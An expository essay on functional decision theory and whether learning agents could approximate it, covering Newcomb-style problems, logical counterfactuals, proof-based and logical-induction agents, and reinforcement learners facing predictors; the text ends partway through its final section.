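# Implementable approximations to functional decision theory for learning agents

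## Predictors, copies and agents that must learn

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose decisions other parties can predict or duplicate. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as a rival to causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two theories philosophers had argued over for decades. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy and every prediction of its decision procedure.

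FDT assumes that the agent has an accurate description of its situation, including which parts of the world depend on its decision procedure. A learning agent starts without this description and has to build one from its observations, with finite computing time, while predictors are already predicting its behavior. Researchers ask whether such an agent could come to choose as FDT recommends, and they test their answers on a small set of thought experiments, most of which decision theorists devised for other purposes.

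### The standard problems

The oldest is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. The agent may take box B alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing).

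In transparent Newcomb, a variant due to Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees the million in box B and must choose whether to take the $1,000 as well.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits the counterfactual mugging puzzle to Vladimir Nesov. In the puzzle, a perfectly reliable and honest predictor, called Omega in the literature, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

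In XOR blackmail, named after the exclusive "or" of logic, an agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000 if either the house has termites or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. The agent has received the letter, which explains this rule.

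In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, an agent and its duplicate sit in separate rooms, and each cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, that one gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both know they reason the same way. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy's choice in place of the predictor's.

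### How causal and evidential agents calculate

Both older theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. (Dollars stand for utility in all of these problems.) They part over which probabilities to use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, wrote the two rules in a form that isolates the difference. Let s be a hidden state of the world, such as the contents of box B, which the agent can neither see nor causally affect, and let U(a, s) be the expected utility of action a when the state is s. Then:

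EDT: choose the action a that maximises Σₛ P(s | a) · U(a, s)

CDT: choose the action a that maximises Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s)

An evidential agent treats its own action as evidence about the hidden state s, so the weight it gives s depends on which action it is considering. A causal agent uses the same weight for every action because the action does not affect s.

Take the evidential agent in Newcomb's problem. Given that it one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99, which makes one-boxing worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that it two-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So it one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum, a slip; a parallel sum a few pages later has the right figure.)

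Let p be the probability the causal agent assigns to box B being full. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent two-boxes. The predictor can follow the same argument and leaves box B empty, so the causal agent typically gets $1,000.

With these payoffs, an evidential agent one-boxes as soon as the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, far below 99%. Everitt and colleagues point out that when the stakes are high enough, a predictor barely better than chance will create this kind of problem. They note that such predictors are everywhere, including employers who guess whether their employees are trustworthy and parents who guess what their children intend. A predictor of an AI system might have its source code.

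Philosophers disagree about whether the causal agent has made a mistake. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 respondents favoured two-boxing and 21.3% favoured one-boxing. Defenders of two-boxing usually argue that the predictor rewards irrationality, so losing money in this problem does not count against a theory of rational choice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor pays for a predicted decision regardless of the reasoning behind it, and that any agent able to one-box predictably can collect the money. They judge a theory by the average utility its followers would get if they faced a problem repeatedly. A philosopher can reject that standard, but a learning agent would find it harder to do without because it learns mostly from payoffs.

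By that standard, CDT does as badly in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy as it does in Newcomb's problem. Defecting brings an extra $1,000 whatever the copy does, so two causal agents both defect and get $1,000 each, whereas two evidential agents would cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

EDT does badly in XOR blackmail. Once the letter has arrived, paying is proof that there are no termites and refusing is proof that there are, so an evidential agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. Suppose the prior probability of termites is 1% and the predictor is never wrong. An agent that would pay receives the letter 99% of the time and loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. An agent that would refuse, as a causal agent would, receives the letter only when it has termites and loses $10,000 on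 average.

In a similar, older objection to EDT, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and an evidential agent declines to stroke a kitten because stroking it would be evidence of infection. EDT's defenders reply that an agent that can feel its own fondness already has this evidence, so stroking the kitten adds none. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this reply doesn't help with XOR blackmail, where an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays.

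Causal and evidential decision theory both do badly in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging. In transparent Newcomb, agents following either theory who see two full boxes compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. The predictor foresees this, so they rarely see two full boxes. In counterfactual mugging, once the coin has landed tails, they compare losing $100 with losing nothing and refuse to pay, so Omega gives them nothing when the coin lands heads.

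### Choosing an action and choosing a policy

Causal and evidential agents go wrong in transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging because of when they decide. They update their probabilities on what they have observed, then compare the available actions. An agent could instead choose a policy, a complete rule for what to do after every possible history of observations, and score each policy by its average payoff over all possible histories. In counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and the policy of refusing is worth $0. The LessWrong post makes a similar calculation, as someone first hearing of the puzzle would, and then raises the question of where the 0.5s come from. They are the probabilities from before the toss, and an agent that has updated on seeing tails no longer assigns 0.5 to heads.

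When nobody predicts the agent, choosing a whole policy in advance agrees with choosing each action when the time comes. The agent would still be content with the best policy's action after any history that can occur, because what it does after one history doesn't affect what happens after an incompatible one. This is no longer true when a predictor reads the policy. For example, what the agent would do if a coin landed tails can determine what it receives if the coin lands heads.

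In Transparent Newcomb, a policy specifies whether to take one box or both if box B is empty, and likewise if it is full, so there are four policies. With a perfect predictor, their results are as follows.

| If box B is empty | If box B is full | What the agent finds in box B | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| take B only | take B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| take both | take B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
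| take B only | take both | nothing | $0 |
| take both | take both | nothing | $1,000 |

The last column never shows $1,001,000 because an agent disposed to take both boxes when both are full never sees them full. A 99% accurate predictor occasionally fills box B for such an agent, but this barely changes the comparison. For an agent that takes both boxes whenever box B is empty, leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box yields $990,010 on average, and taking it yields $11,000.

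Everitt and colleagues found that CDT has one natural version for an agent that acts many times, but EDT has two, since the agent can treat either its next action or its whole policy as evidence. Treating the policy as evidence is not equivalent to choosing it in advance, because an agent that has also updated on the coin landing tails values even the full policy of paying at −$100. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to state FDT over policies, but their paper calculates with single actions because the results are the same in all its examples.

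### The learning agent

All of these calculations assume that the agent knows which problem it faces. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from reward, drops this assumption. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An environment gives a probability distribution over the next observation for every history and next action. The agent's policy maps each history to an action, or to a probability for each action. The probability of a history is the product, over all its steps, of the action's probability under the policy and the observation's probability under the environment.

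A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Later rewards are usually discounted by a constant factor per step so that an endless sum stays finite. (In some papers the agent minimises losses instead, which is equivalent.) The agent starts out ignorant of its environment, so it will make mistakes. Regret measures the resulting shortfall as the gap between the reward of a stated benchmark and the reward the agent gets. The benchmark is usually the best policy for the true environment, and a learner does well if its average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

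In some environments, no learner can guarantee this. If the first action leads irrevocably either to constant reward or to none, and nothing beforehand reveals which action does which, what the agent learns afterward can't help it. Learning theorists therefore work with environments in which the agent can recover from its errors. For Newcomb's problem, that means letting the agent face the predictor repeatedly. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a series of expository posts on a theory of learning that works with sets of probability distributions, treats Newcomb-type problems this way.

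When a predictor is present, the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers becomes a choice between two definitions of regret. A learner that one-boxes in every round against the 99% predictor averages $990,000 a round. A policy of two-boxing would have averaged $11,000, so the learner has no regret relative to that policy. But relative to what two-boxing would have paid with the boxes exactly as the predictor filled them, its regret is $1,000 in every round.

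### Why a predictor does not fit among the hypotheses

A Bayesian learner begins with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior probability for each, and it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict its observations well. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of these hypotheses. If it is, and its prior probability is above zero, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions converge on the right ones along the history it actually experiences. This guarantee does not cover predictions of what would have happened under a different policy, which a learner that two-boxes out of habit needs.

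If the true environment is missing from the list, even the predictions can keep failing. Suppose a learner assumes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the tosses come in runs that double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on. At the end of each long run, the learner assigns a probability of about 2/3 to the side that is about to stop appearing. It corrects itself slowly, and each period of error lasts about twice as long as the one before.

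One could repair that learner by adding the doubling pattern to its list. Adding a predictor or a copy of the agent is much harder, partly because of the computation required. Vanessa Kosoy, who originated infra-Bayesianism, the theory those expository posts introduce, explained why on the podcast AXRP (2021). An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does, and the agent ends up "too big to fit into its own hypothesis space". A world that contains an exact copy of the agent, or a predictor that simulates it exactly, takes at least as much computation as the agent. A faster computer doesn't solve this, because if the agent uses more computation, an exact copy of it does too.

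Perfect models can also lead to a contradiction. If the agent had a perfect model of a predictor that had a perfect model of the agent, the agent would have a perfect model of itself. It could then look up its own next action and do something else. A related problem in game theory, the grain-of-truth problem, arises when several learners try to learn about one another.

It seems right that an agent can learn about something without simulating it. The hypothesis "Box B is full 99% of the time when I one-box" is short, takes little compute to evaluate, and is good enough to earn the agent a lot of money. More generally, the difficulty of a learning task seems to depend on how rich the whole set of hypotheses is, not just on how much compute it takes to run any one of them. But strict realizability requires a set of hypotheses that people can write down without already knowing how the world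 works, that a learner can feasibly search, and that includes an exact description of a world containing the learner. It is very hard to believe that such a set exists outside contrived examples.

The short hypothesis also succeeds because the payout in the original Newcomb's problem arrives after the action. An ordinary environment produces each observation from the actions and observations before it. Everitt and colleagues call this view dualistic, since the environment has no information about the agent beyond its actions, and they consider it accurate for a program that plays chess or Go. It is inaccurate for transparent Newcomb, where the agent sees the contents of box B before it acts, and those contents depend on what it would do if it saw the box full. In counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent would do after tails, in a history that has not occurred.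 No single rule from histories to observations reproduces this dependence for every policy the agent might have, because the rule would need the policy itself as an input.

So a learner whose world contains predictors may be unable to represent that world exactly, and the usual format for hypotheses omits the dependence that an FDT agent exploits. Can an agent that starts out ignorant and has limited computation still learn to make the choices FDT prescribes?

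## Functional decision theory and the counterfactuals it needs

An agent can learn to follow FDT only if FDT specifies a definite action. It does so in the standard problems but not yet in general, because its definition relies on a kind of counterfactual that nobody has worked out how to evaluate.

### Subjunctive dependence

Suppose two calculators both work out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other does too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behavior "subjunctively depends" on that function. They treat an agent's decision procedure as a function that takes in beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. The agent computes this function when deciding, a copy of the agent computes it too, and a good predictor has a model of the agent that returns the same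 answer.

Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe who writes down whatever a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

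FDT can therefore treat a predictor differently from the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The parasite doesn't work out what its host will decide, so an FDT agent's chance of infection stays the same when it imagines stroking the kitten. An evidential agent keeps every correlation between its action and the world, while a causal agent keeps only those that its action causes. An FDT agent keeps the causal ones and those that arise because something else computes its decision function.

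### The decision rule

The formula borrows from Judea Pearl's mathematics of causation. Pearl describes a situation by a probability distribution P over a set of variables and a graph G whose arrows show which variables influence which. To find out what would happen if a variable took some value, he sets it to that value, recomputes everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. He writes this operation as "do". Let V be the agent's utility, E an expected value and x what the agent has observed. Then:

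CDT: choose the action a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), Obs = x]

FDT: choose the action a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

A causal agent evaluates an option by setting the variable for its physical act, whereas an FDT agent sets a variable for the output of its decision function. The FDT agent's graph must therefore include mathematical facts, with arrows from them to the agent's act, the predictor's prediction and anything else that computes the function. In Newcomb's problem, setting the output to "one-box" makes the agent take one box and gives box B a 0.99 probability of being full. The expected utilities are then the same as an evidential agent's, so the FDT agent one-boxes.

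The formulas also differ in how they use the observation x. A causal agent updates its probabilities on x, whereas an FDT agent uses x only to pick which variable to set, namely the function's output on x. An FDT agent that sees a full box can therefore still consider the possibility that the box is empty.

The function appears inside its own definition. This apparent circularity isn't a problem, because a program can contain a description of itself and refer to its own output without knowing what that output is, as Stephen Kleene proved in 1938.

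In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent sets the output of its decision function to a whole policy π and then does what π prescribes for the observations it has. They believe the difference matters only in problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent sit in rooms marked 1 and 2, and they win a prize only if one says "left" and the other says "right". A copy that chooses only its output for room 1 has to guess the output for room 2. It has no reason to prefer either word, and if both copies break the tie in the same way, they say the same word and win nothing. An agent that chooses policies can pick "left in room 1, right in room 2", and both copies will carry it out.

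Write K(π) for the probability distribution over outcomes that would hold, according to FDT, if π were the agent's policy. The map K, the FDT kernel, contains everything that is peculiar to the theory. An agent that has K only needs to do ordinary expected-utility maximisation:

FDT over policies: choose the policy π that maximises Σₒ K(π)(o) · U(o)

Here o ranges over the possible outcomes and U(o) is the utility of each. The hard part is finding K.

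### A blackmail case, step by step

The 2017 paper includes a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The agent has just received a letter announcing that the program is running.

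Causal and evidential agents compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and they pay. The blackmailer foresees this, which is why she blackmails them.

An FDT agent sets the output of its decision function on the input "letter", and considers each value in turn.

1. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and runs the program. The agent pays and loses $1,000.
2. If the output is "refuse", a perfect predictor never runs the program and the agent loses nothing. Suppose instead that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser with probability 0.0009. Then the agent loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average.
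3. Since $900 is less than $1,000, the agent refuses.

It refuses even with the letter in its hand, when it knows that the blackmailer has made her rare mistake and that refusing will cost it $1,000,000. With these stakes an FDT agent refuses as long as the error rate is below 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that it pays when the rate is 0.011%. They presumably meant 0.11%.)

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which calls this kind of verdict "insane". He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, and who knows that no similar situation will ever come up again, so refusing sends no signal to anyone. This person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that, even if people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz admits that neither side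 can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

Soares answered a similar complaint about XOR blackmail in an exchange published by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he and Yudkowsky developed the theory. To predict the agent, the blackmailer has to imagine it holding the letter, and what the agent would do in that situation determines whether the situation becomes real. As Soares puts it, "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". This explains how a policy of refusing keeps letters from arriving, but it doesn't help an agent who got a letter by mistake, which is the case Schwarz is asking about.

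Intuitions may not settle the matter either. In Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver whose predictions are 99% accurate finds an agent dying in the desert. She will take it to the city only if she predicts that it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. Many people think the agent should pay once it is safe. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker is the same problem as transparent Newcomb, where the most common view is that the agent should take the extra $1,000.

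### Do FDT agents end up richer?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents get more utility, and they support this claim with an argument about commitment. A CDT agent that knew it was about to face transparent Newcomb would bind itself in advance to leave the $1,000. If it could, it would rewrite itself to stop using CDT in future problems of this kind. An FDT agent doesn't need to do either. Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange to call a theory correct if following it leads agents to abandon it.

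In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz grants that an ideally rational agent would bind itself to one-box if it knew about the prediction in time. But he thinks that when such an agent reaches the boxes, it is carrying out an earlier plan rather than making a decision, so its behavior doesn't show that one-boxing would be a rational choice at that point.

Another argument uses a story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay, or he can spend $1,000 to flee to Aleppo. He values his life at $1,000,000, and Death has already predicted perfectly where he will be. An FDT agent accepts that it will die in either city and saves the $1,000. A causal agent calculates that it would survive in whichever city it does not expect to be in, so it keeps changing its mind. The philosopher James M. Joyce proposed a procedure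 that resolves this by making the agent 50.05% confident that it will stay, at which point it is indifferent between staying and fleeing. The agent then flees almost half the time, which means it spends $1,000 and still dies.

Suppose this agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give it a 50% chance of living. It declines, because it already values its own choice as if Death's location were independent of it. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, build much of their case for FDT on problems of this type. I think the argument is good even for someone unpersuaded by the blackmail cases, since the agent knows that it is certain to die without the coin. Schwarz reports, though, that most causal decision theorists do not accept that CDT gets such cases wrong.

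In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) gives a case against FDT in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. She erred once in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying that she had predicted "right". The agent is alone in the universe, and nobody will ever predict it again. An FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent that knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one.

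Suppose an FDT agent considers burning to death as bad as losing D dollars. A policy of taking the left box costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, and a policy of taking the right box costs about $100, so left is better unless D is more than 10²⁶. Defenders of FDT compare the agent that finds the bomb to a gambler who accepted extremely favourable odds and lost. The comparison is imperfect because the agent can still pay $100 and live, while a gambler can't withdraw a bet after the dice have landed.

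Causal agents do better when utility is measured from the moment the agent sees the letter or the bomb, while FDT agents do better on average over everything that could have happened. Schwarz agrees that the average is a sensible measure for an engineer who wants an agent to collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime, which is roughly what someone building a learning agent wants. He would still build a causal agent but give it different goals, which works only if the engineer is free to choose them. A causal agent cooperates with its twin if it cares about the twin's prison sentence, and it refuses to pay a blackmailer if it is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin.

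No theory can win everywhere, even on average, because someone could punish its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, in which a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes here, so those who would have one-boxed in the original get $1,000 and those who would have two-boxed get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to call this problem less fair than the original.

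A problem is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition if its payoff depends on behavior in a different problem. But they admit they have no formal definition of fairness. For example, a game could penalize anyone who acts the same way as a certain FDT agent. Its payoffs would depend only on behavior, yet an FDT agent with the same program would always lose, while a causal agent might win. A reader of Schwarz's post replied more practically that people constantly reward those they judge trustworthy, and that demons who reward the untrustworthy are rare. That seems true, but it makes FDT's advantage depend on which predictors are common.

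### Suppositions contrary to logic

All of these calculations used a graph that somebody drew by hand. To see why drawing one is hard in general, suppose an agent's decision function returns "refuse" when it gets the letter. This is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 = 7336 is. An agent that considers paying must therefore ask what would be true if a false mathematical statement were true (a logical counterfactual).

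Yudkowsky and Soares first try to write FDT with an operator that would update P on the supposition that any given logical sentence is true, but they say it is not clear how to define one. They instead make a dependency graph an input to the theory and leave open how to construct it. They write that finding a way to infer these dependencies from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

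Schwarz doubts that the problem has a solution. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that reading, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be both empty and full. The agent also cannot easily assign probabilities under such a supposition. It presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so its probabilities are no longer coherent. It is also unclear how much else should change, including whether a function that gave a different answer in this problem would still give the same answers in others. If it would not, an agent might choose an action because of the benefits of choosing something else in an unrelated problem.

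A variant of counterfactual mugging illustrates this problem by replacing the coin with a digit of π that neither Omega nor the agent has computed yet. Omega asks for money if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, Omega must work out whether the agent would have paid had it been even. With a coin, Omega could run the agent's program on a false observation. But the agent can calculate the digit, so Omega would also have to falsify the calculation inside the agent's program. Nobody has a general rule for which steps to falsify and where to stop.

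Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false, even though that may well be impossible. An FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output, and people seem to manage this. The comparison with mathematicians helps less than it first appears, because a mathematician does not yet know which supposition is impossible, while an agent that knows its own program may be able to find out.

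In MIRI's exchange, Soares adds that any deterministic agent has to reason about impossibilities, because it compares several actions when its program allows only one. On this view, the dispute is about which impossibilities to imagine. Schwarz disagrees. He says that a causal decision theorist who considers taking one box is imagining a scenario where the agent's decision function returned "one-box", and that such an agent is possible.

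Schwarz suggests that an FDT agent could do something similar by supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses this", an ordinary supposition that could have been true. This works for a predictor who studies the agent, because a different agent would have given her different evidence. But it isn't obvious that it works for a copy in another room, because if one of two identical agents had been different, the other would presumably have stayed the same, which would remove the reason to cooperate.

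Another reply is that CDT has the same gap, since a causal agent also needs a graph that the formula for CDT does not supply. Yudkowsky and Soares make this comparison but concede that Pearl has an account of how to learn causal structure from data, whereas no one has an equivalent for logical structure. This may not favour CDT in a world with copies. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself sees its own move matched every time. It might more easily conclude that it controls both moves than work out that the two programs run on separate computers. Its experiments would then give it something like FDT's graph, though by accident and with no guarantee that the graph is right elsewhere.

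### When do two systems compute the same function?

The graph also needs an arrow to all the things that compute the agent's decision function, but the definition of subjunctive dependence gives no way to recognise them. Levinstein and Soares leave this problem and logical counterfactuals for future work.

MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. The two calculators run different algorithms if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same algorithm if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. The foreign calculator is physically the same under both readings. Likewise, whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so would whether an FDT agent should one-box.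 The problem is worse on more permissive accounts of computation, where an agent would have to imagine the US economy changing with its choice if part of the economy happened to match the structure of its algorithm.

One can reply that anyone who thinks the mind is computational also needs a fact about which computation a brain performs. I think that's a fair point, but showing that others share the problem doesn't help an FDT agent decide where to draw the arrows in its graph.

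Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. Suppose Scots tend to one-box, the English tend to two-box, and a predictor looks only at where people come from. On the natural reading, an FDT agent regards this as mere correlation and takes both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor works. Since FDT has no account of the counterfactuals, he says, it is "a promissory note" and not a new theory. Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this family, suggested to him that FDT's proponents could accept two-boxing in these cases.

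Accepting it seems right when the predictor checks only a passport, because a different decision would leave the passport unchanged. The case is harder when the predictor has studied the agent's past choices, which were outputs of the same function on different inputs. Schwarz says the theory leaves open whether those choices would have been different if today's output were different. Predictors of this kind are probably much more common than perfect simulators.

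MacAskill also imagines turning a lesion into a predictor by small steps. At some step the FDT agent must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. But any agent that maximises expected utility switches abruptly when one option's value overtakes another's. If dependence comes in degrees, an FDT agent can switch for the same reason, but it would need a measure of those degrees, which it doesn't have.

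### Agents that search for proofs

Some researchers have tried to do without the graph by letting the agent deduce the consequences of its own output. Let A be the agent's program, and let U be a program that describes the world and computes the agent's utility. U contains A wherever the world contains the agent, a copy of it or a predictor that runs it. The agent knows both programs. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs a, then U outputs u", and when the search ends, it takes the action for which it has proved the highest u. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs A, the agent can prove from the code that U outputs $1,000,000 if A one-boxes and $1,000 if A two-boxes, so it one-boxes.

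In formal logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so an agent can prove misleading statements about actions it doesn't take. Suppose the agent must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and let S be the statement "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". If the agent finds a proof of S and acts on it, it takes the $5. S is then true, because taking the $5 does yield 5 and the agent never takes the $10. Proofs like this, which contain no error but lead the agent to the worse choice, are called spurious.

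Spurious proofs can exist. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Suppose an agent first looks for a proof of S and takes the $5 if it finds one. The system can reproduce the earlier argument that S is true if it is provable. S is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5 if it searches long enough. Agents that search in another order may avoid this, but the basic design does not ensure it.

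The usual repair is to add a rule that if the agent proves it will not take some action, it takes that action immediately. A sound formal system then cannot prove in advance that the agent will leave the $10, which removes the source of the spurious proof. This works for an idealised agent with no limit on its search, but an agent with a limit has to search much further for proofs about its own action than for proofs about utility.

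Löb's theorem can also help programs cooperate. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues studied programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If C is provable, each program finds the proof and cooperates, so C is true. By Löb's theorem C is provable, so both programs cooperate. If they tried to simulate each other instead, neither would finish. A program that defects can't exploit FairBot, because a sound proof system has no proof that the program will cooperate.

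Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but real programs have to stop searching at some point. In 2016, Andrew Critch proved a version for limited searches, which shows that FairBots with a cutoff also cooperate with one another if the cutoff is high enough. A finite program can therefore cooperate with its copies on the basis of a proof that anyone can check.

This achievement is narrower than what FDT needs. FairBot follows a fixed rule. It does not evaluate what would happen if its output were different, and it does not maximise anything. It cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would give it a higher payoff. Checking every proof up to a given length takes time that grows exponentially with the length. These programs are also given their opponent's source code, whereas a learning agent usually has only a record of what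 it has observed.

### Probabilities for logical claims

An agent that relies on proofs alone can't judge a mathematical statement until it has proved or disproved it. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns the statement a probability in the meantime. It works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For instance, if no quick method predicts the distant digits of π, the algorithm eventually gives each possible digit a probability of about 10% before anyone has computed them. The algorithm is computable but far too slow to use.

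An agent can apply these probabilities to its own program. While it is still unsure what it will output, it can compute its expected utility conditional on each possible output and choose the best. This is a step towards an evidential version of FDT, which Yudkowsky and Soares mention and set aside, and for which they lacked a definition of probability conditional on a false logical sentence. This approach succeeds in some of the standard problems. The agent's output and an exact copy's output are the same mathematical fact, so learning one settles the other. The agent therefore one-boxes against a predictor who runs its program, and it cooperates with its twin.

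Conditioning on an output treats it as evidence, as EDT does, but with logical uncertainty added, so EDT's faults return. In XOR blackmail, an agent that has updated on receiving the letter pays, as an ordinary evidential agent does. It could avoid paying by using the probabilities it held before the letter came. But in the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, it would have to use the probabilities it held before calculating the digit, and no principle determines how much other mathematics it should also forget.

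The agent also has little evidence about actions it almost never takes. If it is nearly certain that it will leave the $10, its estimate of what would happen if it took the $10 rests on almost no cases. The estimate can be badly wrong, and the agent will never find out, because it avoids the action. Occasionally taking every action at random would provide more cases, but they would show the agent what happens when it acts at random, which may differ from what would happen if it chose the same action deliberately.

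Yudkowsky and Soares describe a problem with this structure. An agent can take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes it and makes it do the opposite of what it would have done, and it then needs a $1,000 medical check. Suppose the agent believes that it almost always takes the $1. Then it takes the $100 only when a ray has struck, so taking the $100 is evidence of a net loss of $900. An evidential agent therefore takes the $1, and its belief stays true. Causal and FDT agents ignore the correlation and take the $100, which makes the belief false. To do the same, an agent that uses logical induction would have to know which correlations to ignore, and the probabilities alone do not contain that information.

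## What ordinary reward learners do when they are predicted

Engineers give a reinforcement learner a rule for revising its estimates after each reward, and its behavior follows from that rule. They do not tell it which correlations to ignore. When one-boxing pays better, the agent learns to one-box against some predictors, but against others it learns to two-box and its earnings fall as it learns. An agent that learns from payoffs may therefore still need a decision theory.

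### Environments that respond to a policy

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), worked out what standard learning algorithms do when the environment responds to their policy. One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose a manufacturer has each car choose at random, every day, between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which style a car has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and the fall in accidents on careful days presumably justifies the longer journeys. If the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, other drivers find out and start cutting the cars off, and journeys take much longer than they did on careful days when the choice was random.

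Reinforcement learning usually assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. In a Newcomblike decision process they depend on the policy too. If the agent takes action a in state s while following policy π, then:

next state s′: random, with distribution T(s, a, π)

reward: random, with distribution R(s, a, s′, π)

T and R have values even for actions that π never takes, so they define the reward that an agent that always one-boxes would get from two-boxing. For these problems, they also determine the FDT kernel K. One can find K(π) by putting π into both functions and running the process, but the learner doesn't know either function.

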